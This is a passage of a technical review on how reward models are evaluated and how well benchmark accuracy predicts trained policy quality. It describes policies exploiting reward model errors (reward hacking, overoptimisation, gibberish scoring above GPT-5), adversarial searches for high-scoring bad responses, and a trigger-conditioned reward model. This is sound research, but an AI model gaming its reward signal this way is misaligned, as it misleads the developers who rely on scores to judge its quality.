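Elle also tried to shift the models' opinions by adding a description to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female", or an instruction to answer as a member of a group. These additions had very small effects and did not reliably bring a model's opinions closer to the group's.

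Two reward models that rank responses the same way can still train different policies, because training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the scores, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. Elle therefore goes too far in arguing that the consistent order of the groups matters because any two reward models with the same ranking will train the same policy.

The seven models had no common pattern on stereotypes. UltraRM-13b scored stereotyped sentences above their opposites for every group tested, while several others showed no clear preference. Newer models are not uniformly better. Across 24 reward models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that those with higher RewardBench scores tended to show more avoidance of stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but less avoidance of stereotypes about gender (−0.37).

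### Values inherited from the base model

GRM-Gemma2-2B ranked "love" first and GRM-Llama3.2-3B ranked "freedom" first, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The obvious explanation is the difference in base models. To test this, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used a count instead of relying on impressions of word lists.

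The researchers used a psychology dictionary called the Big Two, which sorts words into agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", are about a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", are about relationships. For each of the same ten reward models, the researchers found the median rank of each group of words. They repeated this for 54 versions of the question, half asking about the best thing and half about the worst.

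On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out a general tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question. A model that scored "freedom" highly everywhere would also have ranked it highly as an answer to what the worst thing in the world is.

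The difference is moderate. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so both groups had more communion words than agency words.

A second dictionary covers five moral concerns. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. This difference clearly reversed on negative questions only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, it had the same direction on both kinds of question, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a moral value.

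#### Training on identical data

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues trained two of their own, one starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and the other from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They used the same preference pairs, settings and number of passes through the data for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored every token again.

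With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training and narrowed over the first four saved versions. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its ranking of communion words such as "families". So the preference data pulled the models towards each other, but their rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

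The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The gap depended little on the source of the pairs but did depend on their number, becoming small only at about 100,000. A reward model built from Qwen, a third family of language models, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest amount of data. The two GRM models also still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

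Because the data and settings were the same, the remaining difference must come from the base models. Google and Meta had already tuned these models to follow instructions, so the difference could have come from that tuning or from pretraining. The researchers measured how likely each language model was to answer with agency or communion words. They found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions and in the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text. This is good evidence that the leaning begins in pretraining, at least for these two families.

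### Whether one-word rankings carry over to real answers

The main objection to this method is that policies don't write one-word answers. Reward models learn from responses that are usually sentences or paragraphs long, so the score for a single token may be little more than noise on a kind of input that training never covered. Some of the rankings support this suspicion. GRM-Llama3-8B gave its second-highest score to a control token that marks the end of a text, and it ranked the code fragment ".Nullable" above "happiness".

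The objection is weaker for the top of the list than for the bottom. When Christian and colleagues gave the original question to five instruction-following Gemma models, "Love" was the most likely first token for four of them. A policy could easily produce that answer, so the score for "Love" could affect training. No policy would name a group of people as the greatest thing ever, so the very low score for "homosexuals" can't affect answers to this question. That score would matter if the penalty also applied to ordinary sentences that mention gay people. The ranking doesn't test for this, but comparing scores for sentences that differ only in the group they name could.

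Christian and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that it is unclear how these scores behave in real training. They first respond by searching for longer answers. An algorithm starts from a string of placeholder tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score given by GRM-Gemma2-2B. Many of the patterns reappeared, with love and life near the top and code fragments at the bottom. But one of the high-scoring answers ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which no policy would write either. The search shows that the patterns don't depend on answers being one token long, but they may not hold for normal text.

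The 2026 paper has a better reply, which gives weight only to tokens that a language model might actually write. Let p be the probability that Gemma gives to a token and q the probability that Llama gives to it. The token's score is

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor, the average of the two models' probabilities, makes the score tiny if neither model is likely to write the token. The second, the log ratio, is positive if Llama is more likely to write it. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 30%. The score is 0.175 × 1.79, or 0.31. A junk token with probabilities of one in a quadrillion and one in a billion has a much larger log ratio, 13.8, but its score is less than one hundred-millionth.

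The researchers checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten. They then compared every Gemma 2 model with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap generally grew with model size. So the split between agency and communion doesn't come from junk tokens. However, this test measures the language models that reward models start from, and it still uses one-word answers.

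None of these studies trained a policy against the reward models it had scored. The 2026 paper suggests, without testing it, that the differences will show up most in trained policies because they affect the highest-scoring tokens. The nearest evidence comes from *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), in which researchers trained a reward model to favour a particular kind of response whenever a document contained a trigger. The reward model learned a strong preference, about 0.5 points, but the policy trained on it shifted by only 0.08 to 0.12. The researchers conclude that roughly 17% to 23% of the preference reached the policy. This percentage is rough because it compares a difference in scores with a change in behaviour, but it suggests that training can greatly weaken a preference before it reaches the policy.

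A policy's values after training also depend on the model it started from. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained Qwen and Llama policies in eight combinations of starting model, dataset and method. They gave the policies short stories in which someone has to comment on a friend's bad cake or poem, and estimated how much weight each policy put on being informative and on being kind. Half of the runs used PPO with ArmoRM as the reward model. The Qwen policies put more weight on being informative than the Llama policies did, and training did not close the gap. Two policies trained against the same reward model can therefore end up with different values, so a complete ranking of the reward model's one-word answers would not be enough to predict the values of either policy.

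## Optimisation pressure and the responses no fixed set contains

A tester can score every one-word answer, but ordinary answers run to hundreds of words, and a test can include only a tiny fraction of them. The omissions matter more because training doesn't sample responses the way a test does. It searches for high-scoring responses and makes them more common, so it tends to find errors that a fixed sample misses.

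Suppose one in every 10,000 of a policy's responses is bad but scores higher than the rest. A test with 1,000 pairs sampled from that policy contains 2,000 responses, and there is an 82% chance that none of them is one of these. A single pass of training over 40,000 prompts, with eight responses to each, would produce about 32. Each scores above the average for its prompt, so training makes such responses more likely, and later steps produce more of them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares the policy to an adversary that exploits the reward model's weaknesses, but ordinary training steps are enough to produce this effect even if the policy has no such aim.

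The problem is worse if the test responses come from other language models. During training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. How much harm the missed errors do depends on their type.

### When the errors are random noise

The learned score that training uses is the proxy reward, and the true quality that it should track is the gold reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse the simplest link between the two:

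proxy reward = gold reward + noise

They assume that the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_gold and σ_noise, and that the noise is independent of the response's quality.

Take two random responses to the same prompt. The reward model gets the pair wrong if the noise gives the worse response an advantage larger than the real gap in quality. To find how often this happens, plot each pair as a point, with the gap in gold reward divided by σ_gold on one axis and the gap in noise divided by σ_noise on the other. The two coordinates are independent and have the same spread, so the points scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. The wrongly ranked pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(σ_noise / σ_gold). Dividing the two wedges by the full circle, 2π, gives the error rate, so

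accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ_noise / σ_gold) / π

Wen and colleagues write the same quantity as an integral and solve it numerically. If the noise is as large as the differences in quality, the arctangent is π/4 and the accuracy is 75%.

The model also gives the share of a rise in proxy reward that is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that it is

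real share = σ_gold² / (σ_gold² + σ_noise²)

The variance of the proxy reward is the sum of the variances of quality and noise, and selecting responses for a high proxy reward selects for higher quality and for noise that raises the reward, in proportion to those variances. The table applies both formulas. Its last two columns show the average gain from best-of-16 in standard deviations of the gold reward.

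| Pairwise accuracy | Noise SD / gold SD | Real share of the gain | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.96 | 0.21 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The least accurate reward model shows the largest gain in proxy reward but the smallest real gain, so a developer who watched only the proxy reward would choose the wrong model.

The table applies to pairs drawn at random from the policy's own responses. Many benchmark pairs have a clear gap in quality, which makes them easier, so a reward model that scores 90% on such a benchmark can have a real share well below 0.90.

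Gao and colleagues conclude from the formula that gold reward rises whenever proxy reward does, because the real share is always positive. Under this model, some of the proxy reward gained by hard training is noise, but the responses never get worse. When quality falls in practice, the proxy's errors must be of some other kind.

### How one rare response can reverse the result

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of such an error. A policy can write three responses to a prompt, one of them rare. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the rare response has a lot of.

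| Response | Share of the starting policy | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If a tester samples pairs from this policy and drops pairs of identical responses, the reward model ranks 92% of the rest correctly. Nearly all of these pairs compare the good response with the fair one. The noise model would convert this accuracy to a real share of about 0.94 and predict excellent results.

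Best-of-N gives a different picture:

| N | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | How often it selects the poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.54 | 73% |

Choosing among a few samples helps, because it mostly replaces the fair response with the good one. As N grows, the pool more often includes the poor response, which is selected whenever it appears. The proxy reward rises throughout, while the gold reward peaks and then falls below its starting value. This is overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

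#### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, as with incomes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then have arbitrarily high proxy reward even though they are almost identical to the starting policy and no better in gold reward.

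A policy can make extreme errors much more common with only a small KL divergence from the original policy. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that made them once in a thousand responses would gain about 20 points of proxy reward on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence would allow a gain of less than 0.15.

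Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the gold reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

They examined two reward models to see which case applies. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked light-tailed, as did most of the scores of random token strings, though one set was ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings. The highest-scoring string they found was only about 2 points above an ordinary response, and the Llama model was very unlikely to write it, with a natural log probability of about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

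This is a good sign about those two reward models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also think errors probably depend on quality in practice, so their reassuring result may not apply.

#### Errors far from the training data

Even light-tailed errors can cause harm if they grow as the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may continue to reward extra length after it has stopped helping. This kind of error is called an extremal Goodhart effect, while the effect of independent noise is called a regressional one.

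A reward model can be very wrong about text far from its training data. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless text that scores well with Skywork-V2-8B, the former RewardBench 2 leader that also rewarded triple spaces. The gibberish averaged 33.6 or 43.8, depending on the method, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. The gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt at least 97.6% of the time. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5, so a tester who added random nonsense to a fixed set would have concluded that this reward model handles nonsense well.

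Zhang and colleagues trained their policy without a KL penalty and altered its output to get beyond natural language, so an ordinary policy probably wouldn't end up writing such text. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, a string whose log-probability is −1,340 under the starting policy would need a score advantage of about 1,340β to become common. A fluent wrong answer that the starting policy writes once in a million times needs an advantage of only about 14β. The bad responses most likely to cause trouble therefore look fairly normal.

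### When low test error guarantees low regret

Policy regret is the gold reward lost by training on the proxy instead of the gold reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) ask when low error on test data guarantees low regret in general reinforcement learning.

A small enough average error gives a guarantee if the test data cover everything that a policy could do. The error required depends on the least covered behaviour. If some behaviour makes up a billionth of the data, the error must also be on the order of a billionth, and a few thousand pairs could not establish that for a language model.

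For any fixed level of error above zero, however, some data distributions allow high regret. This happens if a bad policy's behaviours make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error. The proof uses a reward model that is right everywhere except on those behaviours, which it gives the highest possible score. Its average error is below the limit because the data rarely include them, yet the bad policy earns the most reward. The three-response example works the same way, with a poor response that makes up only 2% of the data. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

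These results show that a reward model with low test error can be harmful, but not that a typical one is. Finding out how often and how badly real reward models fail in this way requires measuring them.

### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation

Developers had often seen quality fall during training, but measuring it carefully would have required a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by letting another reward model play the part of the humans. Their method had three steps:

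1. A GPT-3 policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters marked the one it scored higher as better. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10% for testing.
2. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons.
3. They optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning with PPO, and had the gold model score the resulting responses.

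In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. To describe the curves, they used the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best fits for the gain in gold reward were

best-of-N: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient used in training. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

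#### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Nobody has to measure the KL divergence for best-of-N, because it follows from N alone. If no scores tie, it is

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

For N = 16, the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms). It is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. The divergence rises slowly because each doubling of N adds at most 0.69 nats. A developer who tests a reward model with best-of-16 therefore sees only the low-KL part of the curve.

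Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

KL divergence doesn't measure the amount of optimisation equally well for every method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead made the two methods' curves look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

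#### What moved the peak

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping earlier. It did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

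They suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-back comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results gave what they call weak evidence for this. If it holds, a fixed-pair test is informative as long as the test pairs come from the same policy and the same labeller as the training data, a condition few public benchmarks meet.

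#### The gold model's own mistakes

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. Gao and colleagues show what one proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10 it picked the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100 it picked an answer about tornadoes that scored −0.34. With N = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

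The gold model makes mistakes, which are counted as correct in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The proxies and the gold model were all built on GPT-3, so they may share errors. Overoptimisation against human preferences could start earlier than these curves suggest.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the constant α partly reflects independent noise, and that β mostly reflects errors far from the training data, since noise alone can't make the gold reward fall.

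### What later work changed

The 2022 curves came from one family of models, one type of prompt and two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. In that study, correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

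Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, they find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

The argument treats each response as a random draw with its own quality. A small K limits how far the policy can move towards the best responses. A small M limits how many responses the comparisons give information about, and the policy can't reliably pick out good responses among the rest. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation can't produce more real improvement. The amount of optimisation a reward model can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of its training data.

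Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward over all values of N up to 8,192. A curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were flipped at random. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two could not be distinguished. The experiment firmly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. They did not train any policies, so the rule remains untested for reinforcement learning.

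Collecting new comparisons during training can delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β · d · log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describe diminishing gains from repeated rounds.

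A single average can also hide the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robot policies trained on a visual reward model and found that the task success rate rose while one type of failure became more common. A developer watching only for a fall in overall quality would have missed this. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reliably show the problem either, since Wen and colleagues found that the gold reward fell in some experiments but hardly at all in others with similar accuracy.

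### Searching for bad responses that score high

Since training searches for the reward model's errors, a developer can search for them first. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search, so nobody has to guess which features it overrates. To find bad responses with high scores, they proceed as follows:

1. Train a policy on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses.
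2. At each point in a response, take the five next tokens that this policy is most likely to write.
3. Have the reward model score the unfinished response with each token added, and choose the token with the best combination of score and probability. The probability keeps the text readable.
4. Keep the finished response if it scores higher than the good response in the original pair.

Running the same procedure with an ordinary policy and selecting the lowest-scoring responses finds good responses that the reward model underrates. In one case, the search found misspelled instructions for stealing personal data that scored 6.0, higher than the two original responses, which scored 3.4 and 2.8.

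Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to 5% of the training pairs, added the corrected results to the training data, and retrained the reward models. They then tested the new models on responses with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. The new models were on average 35% to 45% more robust to such changes, though slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, so a fixed-pair test would have ranked the more robust models slightly lower.

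The search was better than two simpler methods at finding good responses with low scores. It was only about as good as those methods at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the ones that training exploits. With ten or more candidate tokens at each point, the search found more of these bad responses, but the text was less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method can't generate every possible failure.

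#### Why an empty search proves little

A search can prove that a reward model gives some bad response a high score, but a search that finds no such response may have been too weak. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, show how much the results can depend on the search. They ran several searches against the same reward model and counted only severe failures, where the reward model scored a response above the starting policy's average and a gold model placed it among the very worst.

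On 128 test prompts, neither replacing words with synonyms nor rewriting responses in another style produced severe failures, so these two tests alone would have made the reward model look robust. Training a policy for three times the optimal length produced severe failures on 1.3% of prompts. The paper's own search, which trains a policy to write responses that score high with the target reward model and low with a second one, found severe failures on every prompt.

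The 1.3% also suggests that a strong search finds failures that ordinary training would rarely reach, so developers can't use the search's success rate to predict what the trained policy will do.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the responses they found to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer worked. Policies could then train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the reward model had no errors left.

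Their search also can't find a mistake that both reward models make, because it looks for disagreement between them. According to *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, reward models that share the same pretraining tend to make the same errors. Earlier work suggests that a policy built from the same base model might be especially likely to write the responses they all overrate, but the paper notes that this work didn't test the idea.

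## How well fixed-pair scores predict trained policies

An error that a fixed set misses can ruin a trained policy. To find out how often this happens with real reward models, researchers have recorded the accuracy of several of them on fixed pairs, optimised a policy against each, and checked whether the more accurate reward models gave better policies.

Studies that compare reward model accuracy with policy quality report the result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that more accurate reward models gave better policies, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that more accurate reward models tended to give worse policies. Spearman's version compares only the rankings. If four reward models rank A, B, C, D by accuracy and their policies rank B, A, C, D by quality, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Pearson's version also uses the size of the gaps between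 scores.

Studies of how well fixed-pair scores predict the performance of trained policies must optimise a separate policy for each reward model, so most compare fewer than twenty reward models. The relation they find ranges from almost none to strong.

### With another reward model as the judge

The earliest careful measurements date from 2024. To avoid the cost of human judges, Wen and colleagues used reward models as the gold reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each of the ten in turn as gold and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

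In this experiment, accuracy is how often a proxy ranks a pair of RewardBench responses in the same order as the gold model. The experiment then optimised a Llama 3 policy against each reward model on the same prompts, once with best-of-1,280 sampling and once with PPO without a KL penalty.

#### Measuring policy regret

In theory, policy regret compares the trained policy with the best policy at the same KL divergence from the starting point. Nobody can find that best policy for a language model, so Wen and colleagues used a policy trained directly on the gold reward, with identical settings. Their measure is

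share of gain kept = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

where G is the average gold reward of the policy trained on the proxy, the starting policy, and the policy trained on the gold reward. Suppose the starting policy averages 0.5, training on the gold reward raises this to 2.5, and training on the proxy raises it to 1.7. The proxy has kept 60% of the possible gain and lost 40%. A negative value means that training on the proxy made the policy worse than it was at the start.

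The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the share of gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also checked how the most accurate proxy's policy ranked among the nine. They averaged one divided by its rank, which gives 1 if that policy always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a proxy picked at random. Choosing the most accurate proxy was therefore clearly better than guessing, but it often didn't give the best policy.

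Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes had very different regret. One reason is that accuracy is symmetrical but regret is not. If reward model 3 agrees with reward model 7 on 85% of pairs, each has 85% accuracy when judged against the other. But training on model 3 and grading with model 7 produces a different policy, and a different result, from training on model 7 and grading with model 3. In the experiment the two regrets often differed, so accuracy alone could not have predicted both.

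These results probably overstate how well accuracy predicts trained policies. The ten reward models shared a base model and a training set, and differed only in how many random labels were wrong. Random label errors are mild compared with a bias toward long or flattering responses. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data for each reward model, the correlation for best-of-N was much lower. They suggest that those reward models were too similar for accuracy to distinguish them.

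The correlations are also unstable. For PPO without a KL penalty, the main experiment gave 0.61, but a second comparison with the same reward models gave 0.48, so a difference of 0.1 between two such correlations means little. Adding a moderate KL penalty raised the second figure to 0.67, perhaps because a policy that stays near its starting point is easier to predict. With the penalty, however, the most accurate proxy gave the best policy less often.

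#### Which test pairs predicted best

Wen and colleagues then changed the test set to see what made accuracy a better guide.

The prompts mattered most for PPO. As GPT-4o-written prompts replaced a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy on the pairs and PPO results kept falling, even when the new prompts were only paraphrases of the old ones. The correlation with best-of-N results was less sensitive to paraphrasing. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results on the same prompts. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one kind of prompt can change its answers to another.

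The quality of the responses mattered too. The most useful pairs for best-of-N set a middling response against a poor one, while those for PPO set a very good response against a middling one. Wen and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the policy. PPO pushed it towards responses that the gold model ranked highly, so the reward model's mistakes among good responses mattered more. A benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones doesn't test the distinctions among better responses that matter more for PPO.

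Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, collecting more responses per prompt was generally better than collecting more prompts, though this advantage shrank as the test grew. The advantage also depends on labelling being cheap, because ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. With the number of comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt still helped a little for best-of-N but made no clear difference for PPO.

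Calibration error, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with PPO results, so it was almost no help in predicting the policy's performance in this experiment. A reward model's confidence may still be useful for setting doubtful pairs aside.

### With people as the judges

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using human votes instead of a gold reward model. They built a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

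The first part is 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, comparing 20 strong models in more than 121 languages. A reward model is right on a pair if it gives the higher score to the response the visitor preferred.

The second part tests correctness. Frick and colleagues used five existing benchmarks that a program can grade, covering knowledge, science, maths, code and instruction following. They had four language models each answer up to 500 questions per benchmark, with 32 responses per question. They then dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, with some exceptions, which left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 responses.

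With 32 answers from one model, a tester can plot the quality of the answer a reward model selects as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On the code questions, quality rose and then fell for many reward models, so overoptimisation appeared without any training.

#### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues then chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and trained a policy with each:

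1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all the responses. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response, and one from a random rank became the rejected response. The random rank was the same for all nine reward models.
3. DPO trained a copy of the Llama model on each of the nine sets of pairs.
4. The nine policies went onto Chatbot Arena for six days, together with three unaltered Llama models, and visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

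The table shows the resulting Arena scores, which work like chess ratings. Each is accurate to within about 10 points.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
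| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models failed to improve the policy. They include the largest one, with 340 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 92.5 on RewardBench. The gap between the best and worst policies is 44 points, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

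Reward models' accuracy on the human votes had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the policies' Arena scores, the highest of the seven measures that Frick and colleagues computed from those votes. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots overall had almost no relation to its policy's Arena score. Scores on the correctness questions predicted the policies' Arena scores less well than accuracy on the votes did. Of the five subjects, maths predicted them best.

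The correlation with RewardBench scores was negative. Frick and colleagues read this as a sign that reward models had outgrown the benchmark. The result probably also reflects their choice of reward models that already did well on RewardBench. The small differences among those models may reflect tuning to the test more than quality.

They also tried giving more weight to each reward model's weakest areas. They put its accuracy on each category of prompt, such as coding or maths, on a common scale, then used a score near the bottom of its range instead of the average. The correlation rose to 0.80, and the same change helped with nearly every other measure. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where a reward model is weak, even if the model's average is high.

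#### What nine reward models can show

With so few reward models, chance has a large effect on the correlation. The usual way to find a 95% interval is to take the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation, add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and transform the two limits back. For 0.77 and nine reward models, the calculation is

atanh(0.77) = 1.02, and 1.96 / √6 = 0.80

The limits are 0.22 and 1.82, which transform back to correlations of 0.22 and 0.95. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a positive relation but doesn't show whether the relation is weak or nearly perfect. The rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to count as evidence by itself. The same rise appears across many measures, but that adds less evidence than it seems to, because all of them use the same nine policies.

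The interval also doesn't account for Frick and colleagues having compared many measures and reported the best. The best of several noisy correlations tends to be too high, so a new set of reward models would probably give a lower correlation.

DPO also makes the test easier than full reinforcement learning would. The policy generated its 16 responses to each prompt before training began, so the reward model never had to score strange responses that the policy might drift towards during training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

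### Best-of-N and PPO with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues tested both uses in 2025 and got very different results. Their best-of-N comparison, the largest in the literature covered here, included 113 reward models. For each model, they averaged the quality of the answers it selected on seven standard evaluations, which covered maths, code, instruction following, factual questions, reasoning and chat. The Pearson correlation between these averages and the models' average RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87. The 95% interval, by the same formula as above, is 0.82 to 0.91, although many of the models came from the same developers and are not really independent.

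The benchmark's Factuality domain was the best single predictor. Its Math domain predicted results on maths and code especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven evaluations measures the skills they test.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. The same policy trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor policies, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies at about the level of the DPO version.

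Reporting the best intermediate version of each policy may have hidden some differences. A policy that peaks early and then collapses can score as well as one that stays good.

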